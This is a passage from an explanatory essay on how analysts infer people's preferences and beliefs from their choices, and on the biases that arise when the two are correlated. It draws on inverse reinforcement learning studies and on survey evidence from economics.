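The first expression rewards a close fit to the person's actions. The constraint requires every Qᵢ to be what a soft-optimal planner with belief T would compute for task i. In practice, Reddy and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty on squared violations and check it only at a sample of states when there are too many to list.

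Reddy and colleagues warn that a model fitted to one task can be badly wrong, predicting the best possible next state whatever the person does. Taken literally, that would make all actions equally attractive, so it can't explain someone who clearly prefers one. But the model can still have each popular action lead straight to the target and each unpopular one lead somewhere worse. A second task with a different target makes this harder, because the same action can't lead to both places. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the belief so that a person may be wrong about which action does what, but can only expect results that some action really produces.

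They tested the method on a grid of 49 squares, each of which could be the target. The simulated users mixed up the four direction buttons, either in the same way everywhere or differently from square to square. The fitted beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks, and were much easier to learn when the mix-up was the same everywhere.

They then used the fitted belief to infer unknown rewards from users with the same mix-up everywhere. This recovered accurate rewards, whereas assuming that the users understood the buttons did not. A method that estimated the reward and the belief jointly did better than chance but much worse than fitting the belief first. This gap is probably due more to known rewards than to the algorithms themselves, since only the two-stage method learned from tasks whose rewards it was given. Reddy and colleagues note that their own method usually fails to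 find the right belief without known rewards.

### Twelve players and nine landing sites

The Lunar Lander study had nine tasks with known rewards, one for each possible landing site. Each of the 12 participants played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in an order that varied between participants. The assistant used the fitted belief to work out where a player expected an action to take the craft, then took the action that would actually take it there. With help, players succeeded at landing significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

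Whether this supports sharing beliefs across people depends on whose data went into the model. The main text describes a model trained on each player's own unassisted rounds, but according to the appendix, each participant was assisted by a model fitted to the pooled rounds of everyone who had played before. Reddy and colleagues then fitted a model to that participant alone and found that it was the same as the pooled model. The pooled model had not used the participant's data, so the match is evidence that the players shared a belief.

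However, the method could hardly have detected modest differences. It represented beliefs as weights on 100 randomly drawn settings of the game's seven physical parameters, about as coarse as a grid with two values for each parameter. Only the speed of the game much affected the result. The method could easily have assigned the same model to two players with somewhat different ideas about gravity or engine power.

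The fitted belief was that the game runs more slowly than it does, which is consistent with players seeming to underestimate gravity. But someone who understands the physics perfectly could play similarly if their reactions were slow. The success of the assistance doesn't show which explanation is right, because it reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft is probably easier for anyone to land.

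Hong and colleagues later recorded 10 people playing a version of the same game and saw a similar pattern. Players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers combined all the recordings into one imitation policy, so the result is evidence of a common tendency but doesn't show how much individuals varied.

### What later work has changed

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used a neural network shared across tasks to try to learn everything about how a person plans, including impatience and false beliefs. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator on small grids. For each kind, the network learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. An optimal planner using the inferred rewards collected an average of 89.5% of the maximum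 reward, compared with 79.7% when the researchers assumed soft-optimal choice and 67.0% when they assumed perfect choice.

The figure was 2.6% when the network had neither known rewards nor a starting point close to optimal planning. Starting from optimal planning raised it to 86.4%, so a reasonable assumption about how people plan can provide much of the benefit of known rewards.

The results were less encouraging than the average for the four demonstrators whose beliefs about where their actions would lead were overconfident or underconfident. For all four, learning from known rewards did slightly or clearly worse than the better of the two fixed assumptions, although an analyst wouldn't know in advance which was better. Shah and colleagues also call the assumption that a person has the same bias across many tasks "very strong".

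Researchers have since applied the same idea to artificial agents, whose Q-values they can read directly instead of inferring them from choices. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracts a model of the dynamics from an agent's Q-values for several goals. Among agents trained on four goals in Reacher, a simulated control task, better performers had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error. People are harder to study because their choices reveal only differences in Q within a state.

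Another problem is that beliefs change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Reddy and colleagues' method, like several others, assumes a person's policy stays fixed. Reddy and colleagues expected players to improve, so they varied the order of the assisted and unassisted rounds. Beginners are the most likely to share a misconception, but their beliefs are also likely to change fastest.

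### Mistaking beliefs for tastes, and tastes for beliefs

An analyst who has learned a belief from people with assigned goals usually then assumes that others, whose rewards are unknown, hold the same belief. If they don't, the analyst will mistake the difference in beliefs for a difference in rewards. This happens with person 2 when the analyst assumes that everyone shares person 1's belief.

Hong and colleagues simulated this kind of error. Their demonstrators could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or continue past traps to a more valuable goal, and they underestimated how often they would slip. This made them too willing to head for the goal. An analyst who assumed their beliefs were accurate would presumably conclude that the goal's reward was higher than it was. The error in the estimated reward grew with the error in the belief, but less than proportionally.

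They also prove that, under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the person's actual choices and those the analyst's model predicts from the true reward. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The constant c is small when choices barely respond to the reward, as in the two rooms. For person 2 the divergence is only 0.005, yet the estimated value gap is half what it should be.

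The shared-reward model makes the opposite mistake. If person 2 shared person 1's belief but cared half as much about room A, the model would infer that person 2 doubts that the actions work. The table shows each model's prediction for person 2 after both people learn that the actions always work, assuming the analyst is right about person 1.

| How person 2 really differs from person 1 | Model used | Conclusion about person 2 | Predicted chance of staying in A | True chance |
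|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed control of 0.4 instead of 0.8 | Shared belief | Values A at 0.5 more than B | 56.2% | 62.2% |
| Value gap of 0.5 instead of 1 | Shared reward | Has a believed control of 0.4 | 62.2% | 56.2% |

In this example, person 2 loses 0.25 per step from either error. Suppose an assistant could keep person 2 in room A instead of room B for a fee worth 0.75 per step. If room A is worth 1 more to person 2, an assistant using the shared-belief model would wrongly refuse to pay. If room A is worth only 0.5 more, an assistant using the shared-reward model would wrongly pay.

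The difference matters more when someone seems to want the opposite of what others want. Suppose a third person has log-odds of −0.4 for staying in room A. An assistant using the shared-belief model will conclude that they prefer room B and take them there, even if they want to stay in A and have the controls backwards. An assistant using the shared-reward model will conclude that they have the controls backwards and keep them in A, even if they prefer B.

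The shared-belief model's error is also harder to detect. If each person's rewards are unrestricted, the model fits the choices perfectly whatever belief the analyst picks. The choices can contradict it only if the analyst knows or restricts the rewards, as with assigned goals. A shared reward is easier to reject, because the data can violate the spare equations when beliefs are known, and sometimes fit only an impossible belief when beliefs are unknown.

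## When people's beliefs vary with what they want

A shared-reward model lets people differ only in their beliefs, and a shared-belief model lets them differ only in their preferences, but people in most groups differ in both. A shared-reward model still estimates the average preference reasonably well if preferences and beliefs vary independently. When the two are correlated, the estimate can be larger than anyone's true preference or have the wrong sign, even if the analyst has measured everyone's beliefs correctly.

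### Two people who differ in both ways

Suppose persons 1 and 2 still care only about which room they are in, but no longer care equally. Room A is worth 1.5 more than room B to person 1, whose believed control is 0.8. It is worth 0.5 more to person 2, whose believed control is 0.4. Each person's log-odds of staying in A are half the product of this difference in worth and their believed control, which is 0.6 for person 1 and 0.1 for person 2.

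An analyst who knows both beliefs and assumes a shared reward will look for a value gap D that leaves the same amount unexplained for each person:

0.6 − 0.4D = 0.1 − 0.2D.

The solution is D = 2.5, well above both true gaps. Both sides then equal −0.4, so the analyst will also conclude that people like staying in A 0.4 less than leaving it. The same calculation for room B gives a taste of 0.4 for staying there, though neither person has either of these tastes.

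The analyst's checks don't reveal the problem. The matrix satisfies the rank condition, which depends only on beliefs. The spare equation also holds, because each person's log-odds in the two rooms still add up to zero. The fitted reward reproduces both people's choices exactly, and its errors appear only when beliefs change.

| Believed control, if both people came to share it | Predicted chance of staying in A | True chance for person 1 | True chance for person 2 |
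|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70.1% | 67.9% | 56.2% |
| 0.8 | 64.6% | 64.6% | 55.0% |
| 0.4 | 52.5% | 57.4% | 52.5% |
| 0 | 40.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

A third person could reveal the problem, but only with a lot of data. Someone with a gap of 1 and a believed control of 0.6 has log-odds of 0.3, while the fitted reward predicts 0.35. We would need about 19,000 choices from each of the three people in room A to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level.

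The analyst would do better here by assuming that only the rooms matter. The best single gap is then about 1.3, which at least lies between the true values. This model also fits badly, predicting log-odds of 0.52 and 0.26, and about 1,000 choices from each person in room A would be enough to reveal the misfit. Allowing for tastes for actions hides the misfit when people have no such tastes, although it protects the analyst when they do.

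If nobody has measured people's beliefs, the correlation between beliefs and preferences distorts the estimates of those beliefs instead. An analyst who assumes that both people share the same reward will infer that person 1 believes in six times as much control as person 2 does, when the true ratio is two.

### The size of the bias

Now suppose that there are many people, and that the value gap tends to rise by κ for each unit of believed control C. We can write a person's gap as

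D = D̄ + κ(C − C̄) + u,

where D̄ and C̄ are the averages and u is any other difference in preferences, unrelated to C. The log-odds of staying in A are CD/2. The analyst estimates the gap from how steeply the log-odds rise with control, so with many people the estimate is Cov(CD, C)/Var(C). Substituting for D and multiplying out gives

D̄ + κC̄ + κE[(C − C̄)³]/Var(C).

The last term is zero if beliefs are spread symmetrically around their average, which leaves D̄ + κC̄. The bias is κC̄, and adding more people doesn't reduce it. People with more control have higher log-odds partly because the same gap has more effect on their choices and partly because their gap is larger. The bias arises because the analyst attributes the whole difference to the first reason.

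Between persons 1 and 2, the gap rises by 1 while control rises by 0.4, so κ is 2.5. Their gap averages 1 and their control averages 0.6, so the estimate is 1 + 2.5 × 0.6 = 2.5, as before. The invented taste for staying in A is −κ(C̄² − Var(C))/2, or −0.4.

Since κ equals the correlation between gap and control times the ratio of their standard deviations, we can also express the bias as a proportion of the average gap:

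correlation × (relative spread of preferences) / (relative spread of beliefs),

where the relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If preferences and beliefs have the same relative spread, a correlation of 0.2 makes the estimate 20% too high. If beliefs are only half as spread out as preferences, the same correlation makes it 40% too high. Small differences in belief therefore magnify the effect of any correlation, as well as making the estimate imprecise.

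A negative correlation can reverse the sign of the estimated gap. Suppose we swap the two gaps, so that person 1 has a gap of 0.5 and person 2 has 1.5. Their log-odds are now 0.2 and 0.3, and the shared-reward model gives a gap of −0.5. The analyst will conclude that people prefer room B, although both prefer room A.

Preference differences that are unrelated to beliefs distort the estimates much less. Suppose half the people at each level of control have a gap of 1.5 and half have a gap of 0.5. The average log-odds are 0.4 at a control of 0.8 and 0.2 at a control of 0.4. From these averages, the analyst recovers the correct average gap of 1 and finds no tastes for actions. Pooling the choices themselves instead of averaging log-odds gives an estimated gap of 0.98.

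Estimates from small groups can still be wrong, because preferences and beliefs can be correlated by chance. If the gaps in this example are assigned at random and half the group holds each belief, the estimate has a standard error of 0.5 with ten people and 0.16 with 100, however many choices each person makes. With two people, any difference in preferences is perfectly correlated with the difference in beliefs.

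People may also differ in how much they like an action for its own sake. If people's liking for staying in A rises by μ for each unit of control, the estimated gap is 2μ too high.

The reason beliefs and preferences are correlated often determines the sign of the correlation and helps an analyst judge its likely strength, though the formulas are the same whatever the reason.

### Wishful thinking

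People may believe what they would like to be true. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) models someone who can choose more pleasant beliefs but incurs a penalty for departing from what they would otherwise believe. The best compromise shifts probability towards outcomes the person values.

Wishful thinking can make κ negative, with the people who most want room A believing in the least control, although one might expect the opposite. Suppose everyone's evidence suggests that actions work 70% of the time. Suppose also that wishful thinking adds half of a person's value gap to the log-odds they give to ending up in A, whatever they do. (A shift of this form is optimal if the penalty for changing beliefs is proportional to the KL divergence between the old and new beliefs.) Someone in room A with a gap of 0.5 then thinks they have a 75.0% chance of being there at the next step if they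 try to stay and 35.5% if they try to leave. With a gap of 1.5, the chances are 83.2% and 47.6%.

Believed control is the difference between the two chances, and it falls from 0.39 to 0.36. The person who wants room A more is more confident of being there, but thinks their choice matters less. An analyst who knew both people's beliefs exactly would estimate a gap of −8.7. The estimate is so extreme because these people's beliefs differ only because of their wishes, which barely change believed control. Wishful thinking about one's own skill would instead make κ positive.

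In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues ran five experiments with 1,714 participants to test whether people really think this way. In each trial, participants saw one of two patterns, such as stripes tilted left or right, and could earn a bonus for identifying it correctly. In the first four experiments, one of the patterns carried a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money, whatever the participant answered. The researchers varied which pattern was threatening and measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones.

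Participants were right about 78.1% of the safe patterns and 69.8% of the threatening ones, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The gap ranged from 4 to 17 points across the four experiments and was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. Each participant saw both kinds of pattern, so differences between people can't explain the gap.

This is good evidence that wants can affect beliefs, but pooling goes wrong only if people who want something more hold different beliefs from people who want it less. In the closest comparison to this, raising the size of the loss from £0.10 to £5 made participants more anxious but increased wishful thinking by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. Beliefs seem to have responded more to whether an outcome was bad than to how bad it was. If that is generally true, wishful thinking will matter most when some people hope for an outcome that others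 fear, and less when everyone wants the same thing to different degrees.

The effect also depends on whether people see the outcome as a loss or a gain. In the fifth experiment, Engelmann and colleagues offered 600 people the same possible payments, but described them as losses to half and as gains to the other half. In the loss group, wishful thinking lowered accuracy by about 14 points. In the gain group, participants were about 5 points more accurate when the pattern brought no money. The researchers suggest that some participants hedged by reporting the disappointing pattern, so that they would at least earn the accuracy bonus if they missed out on the gain.

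Earlier experiments mostly used gains and had mixed results. Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis that found wishful thinking in people's predictions, but not in the probabilities they stated. This is mildly reassuring for analysts who use surveyed beliefs, which are usually stated probabilities.

Some people were consistently more wishful than others. Wishfulness in one half of a participant's trials had a correlation of around 0.5 with wishfulness in the other half. More anxious participants tended to be more wishful, though the evidence for this was weak. If anxious people also care more about avoiding the outcome, their beliefs and preferences will be correlated. But some people brace for the worst instead. Among participants who found the instructions easy enough to follow, those who said they did this were less wishful.

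### Attention to what matters

People also have more reason to learn about things they care about. In the theory of rational inattention, a person starts with a prior belief about the payoffs, decides how much costly information to gather, and then chooses. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, extend a model of this kind in which the chance of choosing option j is

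P(j) = w(j) exp(v(j)/c) / Σ w(k) exp(v(k)/c).

Here v(j) is the actual payoff of option j, c is the cost of information, and w(j) is the chance of choosing j averaged over all the payoffs the person thinks possible. The formula resembles the soft-optimal one, but the weights w depend jointly on the person's prior belief, the payoffs and the cost of information.

For example, suppose that doing nothing yields 0, while acting brings a gain or a loss of x, which the person initially thinks equally likely. Let c = 1. Both weights are then one half, so when acting would bring a gain, the person acts with probability exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)). This is 73% if x is 1 and 95% if x is 3. By Bayes' rule, someone who decides to act is also 73% sure of a gain if x is 1 and 95% sure if x is 3. Two people with the same prior and the same access to information can therefore end up with different beliefs just because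 one has more at stake.

In the two rooms, this would give people with larger gaps more accurate beliefs. If newcomers typically start by guessing that their control is 0.4 and it is really 0.9, those who care most about room A will end up with the highest estimates of their control, and κ will be positive. If it is really 0.1, they will end up with the lowest estimates, and κ will be negative.

Kristensen and Zhu show that, with enough variation in the data, an analyst can recover parts of such a model without knowing people's priors. If people don't differ in unobserved ways, the analyst can recover the prior too. If they do, the analyst has to assume that the prior isn't too far from the truth, which rules out large errors in belief.

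The theory doesn't predict how strong the effect is in practice, but one of Engelmann and colleagues' experiments gives some idea. Participants had up to 40 seconds to judge whether an array of 100 dots contained more red or more blue, so they could improve their accuracy by counting. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from £0.05 to £10 made them take longer, but improved accuracy by only about 1.6 percentage points. In the other experiments that varied the bonus, where extra effort was less useful, accuracy didn't detectably improve. A two-hundredfold difference in stakes had a much smaller effect on what people believed than the prospect of a loss did. Outside the laboratory, people can spend weeks researching a decision, so the effect may be larger.

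Investors who pay more attention don't seem to be especially optimistic or pessimistic. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (*Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, 2019) asked clients of Vanguard, a large American investment firm, what returns they expected from the stock market, and linked the 46,419 responses to their accounts. How often clients logged in was not strongly correlated with the return they expected. Attention could still be linked to accuracy, since it is hard to say what the right expectation would have been.

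### Investors' preferences and expectations

To measure the correlation directly, researchers have to ask the same people about their beliefs and their preferences. In *Heterogeneity in Expectations, Risk Tolerance, and Household Stock Shares* (2020), Ameriks, Kézdi and colleagues surveyed 4,414 Vanguard clients about both. They measured risk tolerance by asking people to choose between a guaranteed amount of spending money for a year and a 50–50 gamble that would either double that amount or cut it by some percentage. They also asked about the next year's stock returns, and they used more than one question on each topic, which let them separate real differences between people from noise in their answers.

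They concluded that preferences and beliefs were only weakly related. They estimated that someone whose risk tolerance is one standard deviation higher expects a return about 0.4 percentage points higher. Expected returns have a standard deviation of about 6 points across people, so the correlation is roughly 0.06.

We can use the bias formula to see how much this matters. In the standard model of portfolio choice, the share of wealth a person holds in stocks is proportional to their risk tolerance (a preference) times the return they expect above the safe rate (a belief), as in the two rooms. If the safe return is zero, an analyst who assumed that everyone had the same risk tolerance would overestimate the average by about 4%.

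Correlations can be larger when the preference concerns the thing people have beliefs about. *Four facts about ESG beliefs and investor portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2025) reports a later survey of Vanguard's clients about funds that choose companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) grounds. Respondents gave the ten-year returns they expected from ESG investments and from the whole stock market, and their main reason, if any, for investing in ESG.

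| Group of investors | Expected ESG return minus market return, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Main reason is that it is the right thing to do | −1.0 |
| Main reason is protection against climate risk | −0.7 |
| See no particular reason to invest | −3.6 |
| Highly concerned about climate change | −1.0 |
| Little concerned about climate change | −4.8 |

People with more reason to want ESG investments also expected higher returns from them. Concern about climate change accounts for about 8% of the variation in expected returns, a correlation of about 0.28. Investors who are more concerned may also like holding ESG funds regardless of returns. A model that assumes everyone likes ESG funds equally would attribute some of these investors' holdings to their higher expected returns, and would therefore overestimate how much investors care about returns.

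The correlation probably doesn't explain the whole link between beliefs and holdings. Among investors whose main motive was ethical, 11% of those who expected ESG investments to beat the market by more than half a percentage point a year held some, compared with 4% of those who expected them to trail it by more than half a point. But even within this group, the people with the strongest ethical views may be the most optimistic.

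Wishful thinking could explain the pattern. Alternatively, people who expect poor returns may become sceptical of the idea and say in the survey that they see no reason to invest. Concern about climate change is also partly a belief, since it depends on how much damage people expect.

In the same survey, investors in counties that leaned Democratic in the 2020 election expected ESG investments to trail the market by 1.9 points a year, compared with 2.4 points in Republican counties. That difference is fairly small. The difference in concern about climate change was more striking, with 54% of investors highly concerned in Democratic counties and 38% in Republican ones. But the researchers knew only how each person's county had voted, so these figures probably understate the differences between individual Democrats and Republicans.

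### Shared causes

Beliefs and preferences can also be correlated because something else, such as wealth, affects both. In Ameriks and colleagues' estimates, people with twice as much wealth are about 4% more risk tolerant but expect stock returns about half a percentage point lower, which lowers the correlation. People who think they are more likely to reach old age are more risk tolerant and more optimistic about stocks, which raises it. A weak overall correlation may therefore result from several stronger influences that partly cancel out, and they might not cancel in another population.

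Adjusting for wealth, age, education and about a dozen other characteristics hardly changes the estimated link between risk tolerance and expected returns. In the larger survey of stock market beliefs, Giglio and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of expected return went with a 0.67-point higher share of the portfolio in stocks, or 0.69 points after adjusting for age, gender, region and wealth. If those characteristics caused a strong correlation between beliefs and preferences, adjusting for them should have changed the estimate more.

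Stable differences between individuals accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's answers, and neither demographics nor past returns explained much of those differences. If some people are lastingly optimistic for reasons nobody has identified, the same reasons might also affect what they want.

Following the same people over time removes the effect of preferences that don't change. Giglio and colleagues found that when a person's expected return rose by one percentage point between surveys, their share in stocks rose by 0.23 points as a result of trading, or 0.59 points among those who had traded. The comparable figure for differences between people, also corrected for noisy answers, was 1.18. If optimists are more risk tolerant, that could explain part of the gap, because it would inflate the comparison between people. But the gap is weak evidence that optimism and risk tolerance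 are correlated, since investors trade infrequently and many hadn't yet acted on their new beliefs.

Even a response of 1.18 is far below the roughly 6 that the standard portfolio model predicts for plausible levels of risk aversion. If optimists were more risk averse, that would explain the gap, because their caution would offset their optimism and make investors seem to respond weakly to expected returns. Giglio and colleagues consider this unlikely, citing earlier work by Ameriks and others, and attribute much of the gap to inattention, infrequent trading, taxes and lack of confidence. The small positive correlation between risk tolerance and expected returns is also the opposite of what the risk-aversion explanation requires.

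### Who ends up in the data

Beliefs and preferences that are unrelated in the population can be correlated among the people an analyst observes. Take four equal groups, one for each combination of a gap of 1.5 or 0.5 with a believed control of 0.8 or 0.4. Suppose using the rooms at all takes some effort, and people with both the smaller gap and the lower believed control don't use them.

Of the people who remain, those with a control of 0.8 have average log-odds of 0.4, as before. But the remaining people with a control of 0.4 all have the larger gap, so their log-odds average 0.3 instead of 0.2. The shared-reward model now gives a gap of (0.4 − 0.3)/0.2 = 0.5, which is half the population average. It also gives a spurious taste of 0.2 for staying in A. The people who use the rooms have an average gap of 1.17, so the estimated gap is even further from the truth for them.

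This kind of selection is likely whenever people choose whether to take part, because someone who doubts that an activity works will usually take it up only if they badly want what it offers. Ameriks and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why the wealthier investors in their sample expected lower returns. Nearly everyone in the sample owned stocks. If investing has fixed costs, people with little wealth will pay them only if they expect high returns, while the wealthy may invest even if they expect modest ones. Wealth and expected returns may therefore be negatively related among stockholders even if they are unrelated in the general population.

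People also select themselves by deciding whether to answer a survey. In Giglio and colleagues' first study, only 2.5% to 4% of clients responded when first contacted. Those who took part had an average of $520,000 at Vanguard, about twice as much as those who didn't, and they traded and logged in more often. The weak correlation between risk tolerance and expected returns also comes from a survey of Vanguard clients, with a response rate of 7.4% in its first round. That correlation may hold among wealthy investors who are willing to answer questions, but people who avoid the stock market could combine beliefs and preferences quite differently.

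## Designs and estimates that allow for correlation

An analyst can avoid the bias from correlated beliefs and preferences by comparing one person's choices before and after that person's belief changes.

Take the correlated pair again. Person 1 has a value gap of 1.5 and a believed control of 0.8, and person 2 has a gap of 0.5 and a believed control of 0.4. Suppose the actions really work 95% of the time, so the true control is 0.9, and an experimenter convinces both people of this. Person 1's log-odds of staying in A rise from 0.6 to 0.675, and person 2's rise from 0.1 to 0.225. We divide each rise by half the change in that person's believed control:

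person 1: 0.075 / (0.5 × 0.1) = 1.5

person 2: 0.125 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

These are their true gaps, whereas the shared-reward model estimated both at 2.5. A constant liking for the acts that aim at room A would cancel out, as constant costs did in repeated surveys.

In larger problems, each person can take the place of two people who share a reward and hold different known beliefs. The rank condition then applies to each person separately, and we don't need to assume that different people want the same things.

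### What the comparison assumes

The information must change people's beliefs without changing their preferences. Suppose hearing about the actions also makes staying in A slightly more appealing in itself, adding 0.025 to each person's log-odds of staying. The estimated gaps become 2.0 for person 1 and 0.6 for person 2. Person 1's estimate is further off because their belief hardly changed, so a small side effect looks like a strong response to that change.

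The analyst also has to measure the new belief, because people may not fully accept what they hear. If person 2's belief about control moves only halfway, to 0.65, their log-odds rise by 0.0625. An analyst who assumes that the belief is now 0.9 will estimate a gap of 0.25, half the true value.

When nobody has measured the new beliefs, the analyst can at least try a range of assumptions about them. Bonhomme and Denis do this for their predicted tax by varying how likely people think the tax is to remain next year. At one extreme, people's expected income falls by the full amount of the tax, and at the other it doesn't change.

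People who already know the truth reveal very little. To estimate each gap with a standard error of 0.1, we would need about 13,000 choices in room A from person 2 both before and after the correction, but about 350,000 from person 1.

### Earnings and the choice of a degree

Wiswall and Zafar (2011) used this design in *Determinants of College Major Choice* to estimate how much expected earnings affect students' choice of major. Students who like economics may also expect to earn a lot from it. A comparison between students would then overstate the effect of expected earnings by including some of the effect of liking the subject.

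They surveyed undergraduates at New York University online in May and June 2010 and analysed the answers of 488. The students divided 100 percentage points among five outcomes: graduating in business or economics, in engineering or computer science, in humanities or other social sciences, in natural sciences or maths, or not graduating. For each outcome, they also said how much they would expect to earn at different ages, how able they thought they were compared with others in that field, and how likely they would be to work and to marry.

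The students then saw the actual earnings and employment rates of Americans aged 30, including separate figures for men and women with each kind of degree. A few minutes later, they answered questions about their own futures again. Many had been badly wrong about the population figures. On average, students had overestimated the earnings of women with business or economics degrees by 31%. After seeing the figures, they lowered their own expected earnings in that field by an average of 12% and raised what they expected to earn without a degree by 33%.

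If b is the effect of expected earnings, the model behind the simplest comparison is

log-odds of a field over humanities = taste for the field + b × log of expected earnings relative to humanities.

Subtracting a student's first answers from their second removes the taste. The table gives the estimates of b, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | All students | First- and second-year students |
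|---|---|---|
| Between students, before the information | 1.61 (0.14) | 1.64 (0.15) |
| Within students, before and after | 0.15 (0.10) | 0.26 (0.11) |
| Within students, omitting earnings revisions above $50,000 | 0.28 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.15) |

The comparison between students implies that doubling the expected earnings in a field would roughly triple the odds of choosing it over humanities. The main within-student comparison implies that it would raise those odds by about 11%. That estimate isn't clearly different from zero, but all the within-student estimates are far below those from comparing different students.

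Wiswall and Zafar also fitted a fuller model that includes lifetime earnings, uncertainty about earnings, ability, working hours and marriage. According to this model, a 1% rise in expected earnings in a field at every age increases a student's chance of graduating in it by 0.04% to 0.06%. When they fitted the model only to the answers students gave before receiving the information, and assumed that tastes were unrelated to beliefs, the increase was 0.30% to 0.48%. In the fuller model, tastes account for most of the differences between fields in how likely students are to choose them.

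The correlation between tastes and expected earnings may be fairly weak. The estimated tastes vary a great deal, with standard deviations between 2.7 and 4.1 in log-odds. If the logarithm of relative expected earnings has a standard deviation of about 0.5, a correlation of around 0.2 would be enough to raise the estimate from 0.15 to 1.61.

### How far to trust the college estimates

Noise could explain some of the drop, because subtracting one answer from another magnifies it. Noise would have to make up about 91% of the variance in the students' revisions to reduce a true effect of 1.61 to 0.15. Wiswall and Zafar asked another 115 students the same questions twice without giving them any information, and concluded that noise makes up less than 2%. That may understate the noise among students who saw the figures, because they had a reason to rethink their answers and may have made new errors,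 while students with nothing new to consider may have repeated their first answers. Students' mistakes about average earnings also explain only 1.4% of the variation in how they revised their own expected earnings, so other influences could account for much of it.

The information may have changed beliefs other than expected earnings. After seeing it, students rated their own ability more highly in every field, by an average of 3 to 11 points out of 100. The fuller model includes these ratings but can't include beliefs that nobody asked about. If students inferred that well-paid jobs are less pleasant than they had thought, the within-student estimate would understate how much they care about money.

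Students also had only a few minutes to reconsider, and about a third didn't change their reported chances of graduating in any field. Wiswall and Zafar followed up 115 of the original students nearly two years later. Of the 18 who had changed their most likely field after seeing the information, 14 were now studying the new one. This suggests the stated changes were mostly sincere, although there was no comparison group to show how many would have switched anyway.

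In the two-room calculation, we found each person's gap from that person's own change, but Wiswall and Zafar have too few answers from each student to do this. They let students' tastes for the fields differ but assume that everyone values money in the same way. If we similarly fitted one gap to the changes of both persons 1 and 2, we would get 0.54, which is close to person 2's gap because person 2's belief changed more. If we also allowed for a general shift in everyone's choices, as Wiswall and Zafar do for each field, we would get 0.25, which is below both true gaps. The college estimate could be too low for the same reason if the students who care most about earnings already knew the most about them.

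### Waiting for beliefs to change

Beliefs also change without an experiment, and Bonhomme and Denis used such changes by comparing each of 768 Italian households with itself across survey waves two or three years apart. At a given current income, a household that expected 10% more income the next year spent about 2% more. Leaving out expectations raised the estimated effect of current income on spending from 0.44 to 0.58, because households with higher incomes also tended to expect higher incomes.

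Over a gap of years, people have time to act on their new beliefs, but their preferences can also change. A household that has had a baby may expect a lower income and also want different things. Bonhomme and Denis adjust for family size and the number of children, but still have to assume that underlying preferences stay constant. That assumption is much safer over a gap of a few minutes, as in the college study.

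### A joint distribution with a free correlation

Analysts often have only one round of data. In that case, they can model rewards and beliefs together and estimate the correlation between them, instead of setting it to zero as the simpler hierarchical models do.

Suppose we have measured believed control C for many people. We allow everyone a shared taste t for staying in A, and let the average gap rise by κ for each unit of control. The average log-odds of staying in A among people with control C are then

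t + C × [D̄ + κ(C − C̄)] / 2,

where D̄ and C̄ are the population averages. If κ is zero, this is a straight line in C, and otherwise it is a curve. Add a third person with a gap of 1 and a control of 0.6 to the correlated pair. The log-odds at controls of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the only curve of this form through all three has t = 0, κ = 2.5 and an average gap of 1, which are the true values.

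The correction depends entirely on the middle person's log-odds being 0.3 instead of 0.35, and detecting that difference takes about 19,000 choices from each person. Even then, the same choices also fit three people who all have a gap of 1 but whose tastes for staying in A are −0.1, 0 and 0.2. Letting the correlation vary therefore still requires an assumption, now about the shape of the relationship between beliefs and tastes.

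Other data can make the shape matter less. In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) studied the ultimatum game with a representative sample of Dutch adults. Each of 377 proposers chose how to divide €10 and estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each possible offer. Another 335 people said which offers they would accept. These responders faced no uncertainty, so their answers depend only on their preferences and help show how preferences vary in the population.

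Bellemare and colleagues allowed for a correlation between people's dislike of ending up with less than the other player and their optimism that offers would be accepted. More optimistic people tended to mind less about being behind, and the correlation was significant. A model without this correlation would attribute some of its effect on offers to beliefs. Because each proposer made only one offer, the estimated size of the correlation depends partly on assuming that unobserved differences in preferences follow a particular bell-shaped distribution and are much the same among proposers and responders.

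### Adjusting for traits

A simpler approach is to compare only people with similar observed traits, such as age, wealth and education. This works if beliefs and preferences are unrelated among people with the same traits.

In the college study, controlling for observed traits wasn't enough. The estimate of 1.61 from comparing students adjusts for gender, ethnicity, grades, test scores and parents' education and income, but it is still about eleven times the main within-student estimate. Wiswall and Zafar could check why because, once they had estimated the effects of earnings and the other factors, they could work out each student's tastes from what remained. Men, Asian students and students with high maths scores had stronger tastes for the other fields relative to humanities, but all the observed traits together explained only about 20% of the variation in tastes.

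Adjusting for traits can also make the remaining bias worse. If traits explain much of the variation in beliefs, people with the same traits will hold similar beliefs. By the earlier bias formula, any remaining correlation then causes more bias. It is worth checking how much variation in beliefs remains before relying on the adjusted estimate.

### Shifting beliefs at random

An experimenter can make people's beliefs differ through an influence unrelated to their preferences, rather than adjusting for what already makes beliefs differ. Economists call this influence an instrument, and the analyst uses only the variation in beliefs that it causes.

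Suppose half of a large group resemble person 1 and half resemble person 2. We pick people at random and convince them that their control is 0.9. Their average log-odds of staying in A are 0.45, compared with 0.35 for everyone else, and their average believed control is 0.9, compared with 0.6. The estimated gap is

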